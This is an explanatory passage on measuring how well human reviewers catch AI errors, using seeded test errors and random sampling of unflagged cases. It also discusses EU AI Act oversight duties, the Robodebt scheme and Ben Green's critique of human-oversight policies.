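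A manager can learn almost nothing about one reviewer from five tests. If all six reviewers catch 90% of errors on average, each still has a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five, so two or three will probably look worse by luck alone. Managers should pool early results and use them to judge the review process.

The catch rate also has to be high enough for the purpose. Suppose the organisation can tolerate 80 uncorrected errors a day. Since 40 errors never reach the queue, reviewers can miss at most 40 of the 160 that do, so they have to catch at least 75%. Catching 27 out of 30 in a test falls just short of showing that they do, whereas catching 270 out of 300 is easily enough to show it.

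Planted errors don't measure how often reviewers reject correct AI answers. To measure that, a team can have a specialist recheck a sample of the answers its reviewers overturned, or add some cases whose AI answer it already knows to be correct. The airport's system counted rejected bags that contained no fake item, but this didn't measure mistaken rejections because screeners had rejected many of those bags for legitimate reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

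### When the tests go wrong

Reviewers may learn to spot the fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images. After correcting for how they had chosen the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such images were more common when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%).

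Suppose reviewers recognise a third of the planted errors as fakes and catch all of them, but catch only 70% of the rest. Their measured catch rate is 80%, ten points too high. Worse, they may start looking for signs of a fake instead of signs of an error. Real past mistakes, presented as complete cases, are harder to recognise as tests than correct answers that someone has altered. The team should also retire each test before reviewers have time to tell each other about it.

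Tests also make errors seem more common, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Airports use this effect deliberately to keep screeners expecting a threat. In the looser queue, the effect would be small, because adding 11 tests a day raises the share of cases with an error only from 14% to 15%. But a supervisor checking 300 unflagged cases would normally see one or two errors, so three planted ones would roughly triple the apparent rate. The catch rate measured with those tests may then be too high for days without them, so a team that tests for a month and stops shouldn't assume the result still holds.

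The feedback can mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake threat. Likewise, if a reviewer questions a real AI answer, the software shouldn't respond with "this was not a test", because the reviewer may take that to mean the answer is right.

Hunter and colleagues warn that these tests could hurt staff morale, since people may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment. Some might switch to an AI tool that their employer doesn't monitor, and others might start rejecting good advice. They propose explaining the purpose in a debriefing after each test, and giving a simple warning first and training only if the problem continues.

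The tests will probably cause less resentment if managers first use them to improve the work. The EDPS argues that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system let so many alerts pile up before they ask why the controller didn't act. Disciplining someone for missing two of five errors may punish bad luck, and it gives the whole team a reason to hide their mistakes.

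### Sample the decisions that went through

Seeded tests can't reveal errors that never reach a reviewer, so random checks of unflagged cases are still necessary. In the running example, a sample of 300 from the 8,860 unflagged cases will contain one or two of the 40 errors on average, and about a quarter of such samples will contain none. By the 3/*n* approximation, 300 cases with no errors suggest a true rate below 1%, but 1% of 8,860 is 89 errors a day, more than twice the actual number.

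Repeating the sample helps more than studying one sample closely. Ten weekly samples would contain about 14 errors, enough to estimate the error rate at between roughly 0.3% and 0.8%. At six minutes per case, each sample takes 30 hours.

The EDPS warns that checking a sample of decisions reveals errors only after those decisions have taken effect, and can miss a problem that affects a small group of people. It recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

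Suppose 860 of the unflagged cases are scanned forms and contain 20 of the 40 errors. A sample of 150 scanned forms and 150 other cases would contain about four errors instead of one or two. But the team then has to weight each group's error rate by the group's size, because four errors in 300 would otherwise suggest an error rate of 1.3%, about three times the true one.

Approved cases need a separate sample, which also checks the seeded tests. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors in the looser queue, 16 errors remain among 996 approved cases, and a sample of 300 should contain about five. If it contains 15, reviewers are probably catching only about two thirds of real errors, and the seeded ones are too easy.

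### Decide what to change

A low catch rate shows that something is wrong with the review. The pattern of misses helps to show what.

| Result | What to change first |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more planted errors late in a shift or on busy days | Load: shorten the queue or add breaks and staff |
| Reviewers miss errors that colleagues catch without the AI's answer | Display: show the original evidence, or hide the AI's answer until reviewers record their own |
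| Colleagues miss the same errors without the AI's answer | Staffing: send these cases to specialists or train the reviewers |
| Samples find many errors in one type of unflagged case | Threshold: escalate more of that type |
| Reviewers notice errors but approve the cases anyway | Management: change the targets or give reviewers more authority |
| Reviewers start to stop more good cases after testing begins | Feedback: show them correct answers as well as errors |

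The catch rate also affects the threshold directly. With a $5 review and a $500 error, the threshold was a 1.1% chance of error for reviewers who catch 90% of errors. If the tests show that they catch only 60%, it rises to 1.7%. Changing the threshold before investigating why reviewers miss so many errors would be a mistake, because a shorter queue or a better screen might restore the 90% catch rate.

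The team should change one thing at a time, then retest with new errors. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 85%, it needs about 120 tests before the change and 120 after. At 11 tests a day, each round takes just over two weeks. Smaller improvements take much longer to confirm.

Teams may also want to decide in advance when to stop relying on human review, such as when reviewers do more harm than good. Suppose reviewers catch 20% of the errors in the looser queue, or 32 a day. That saves $16,000, and the reviews cost $5,700. If each needless reversal costs $500, the benefit disappears once reviewers overturn about 21 of the 980 correct answers, or just over 2%.

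A second limit is the number of errors the organisation can tolerate. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors may be worth their pay but still miss too many. If changes to the load, display and staffing don't raise the catch rate enough, the organisation should stop counting the review as a safeguard. It can restrict the AI to decisions that are easy to reverse, add automatic limits, or give the cases to people who work without the AI. Hunter and colleagues include removing AI from the workplace as an extreme option.

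The EDPS similarly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations, even before any test has failed.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. These include systems used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

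The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

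When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exceptions, including in policing and border control. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

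Neither list mentions a minimum catch rate or a seeded test. The duty on automation bias is also fairly weak, because it requires only that people be able to stay aware of the bias, and there is good evidence that awareness alone doesn't prevent it. Still, a company that claims its system can be overseen "effectively" will find the claim much easier to defend with test results.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, Article 14 and the related duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

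The same law softened a training duty that has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers must now support the development of their staff's "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software is meant to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, so they don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images, such as mammograms, doesn't qualify. The condition is about what the software is meant to allow, so a product could meet it even if doctors seldom looked at the basis for its advice.

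### Power to act on an error

A reviewer may see an error and still be unable to stop it. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the group, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients, staff were rewarded for meeting targets for the number of notices, and many processed them without proper review. A test with seeded errors would expose both problems if it scored the final decision rather than whether the reviewer noticed the error.

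Tests should cover unfair decisions as well as factual mistakes. The EDPS reports an EU study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with AI recommendations. Those who had recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones. An organisation could test for this by planting two applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and the AI's recommendation, and giving them to different reviewers.

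### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies can then do harm by making faulty algorithms seem legitimate. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the person who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification and evidence to democratic review.

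One reply is that tested oversight is better than none. If reviewers in the running example catch 60% of the errors they see, they stop 96 of the AI's 200 daily errors, and it would make little sense to let those 96 through because the reviewers miss the rest. This argument is convincing when the system will be used anyway, but an agency can make it only if it has tested its reviewers. The argument is also compatible with much of Green's proposal, since seeded tests can supply the evidence Green asks for.

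A high catch rate is a much weaker defense when the fault lies in the system's basic design. In 2020, the UK exams regulator used an algorithm that adjusted students' grades according to their schools' past results, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. A reviewer checking one student's grade could have confirmed that the algorithm had applied its formula correctly and left an unfair formula in place. Catching every planted mistake wouldn't fix the formula, so an agency should have to justify the formula before it cites its reviewers' catch rate.
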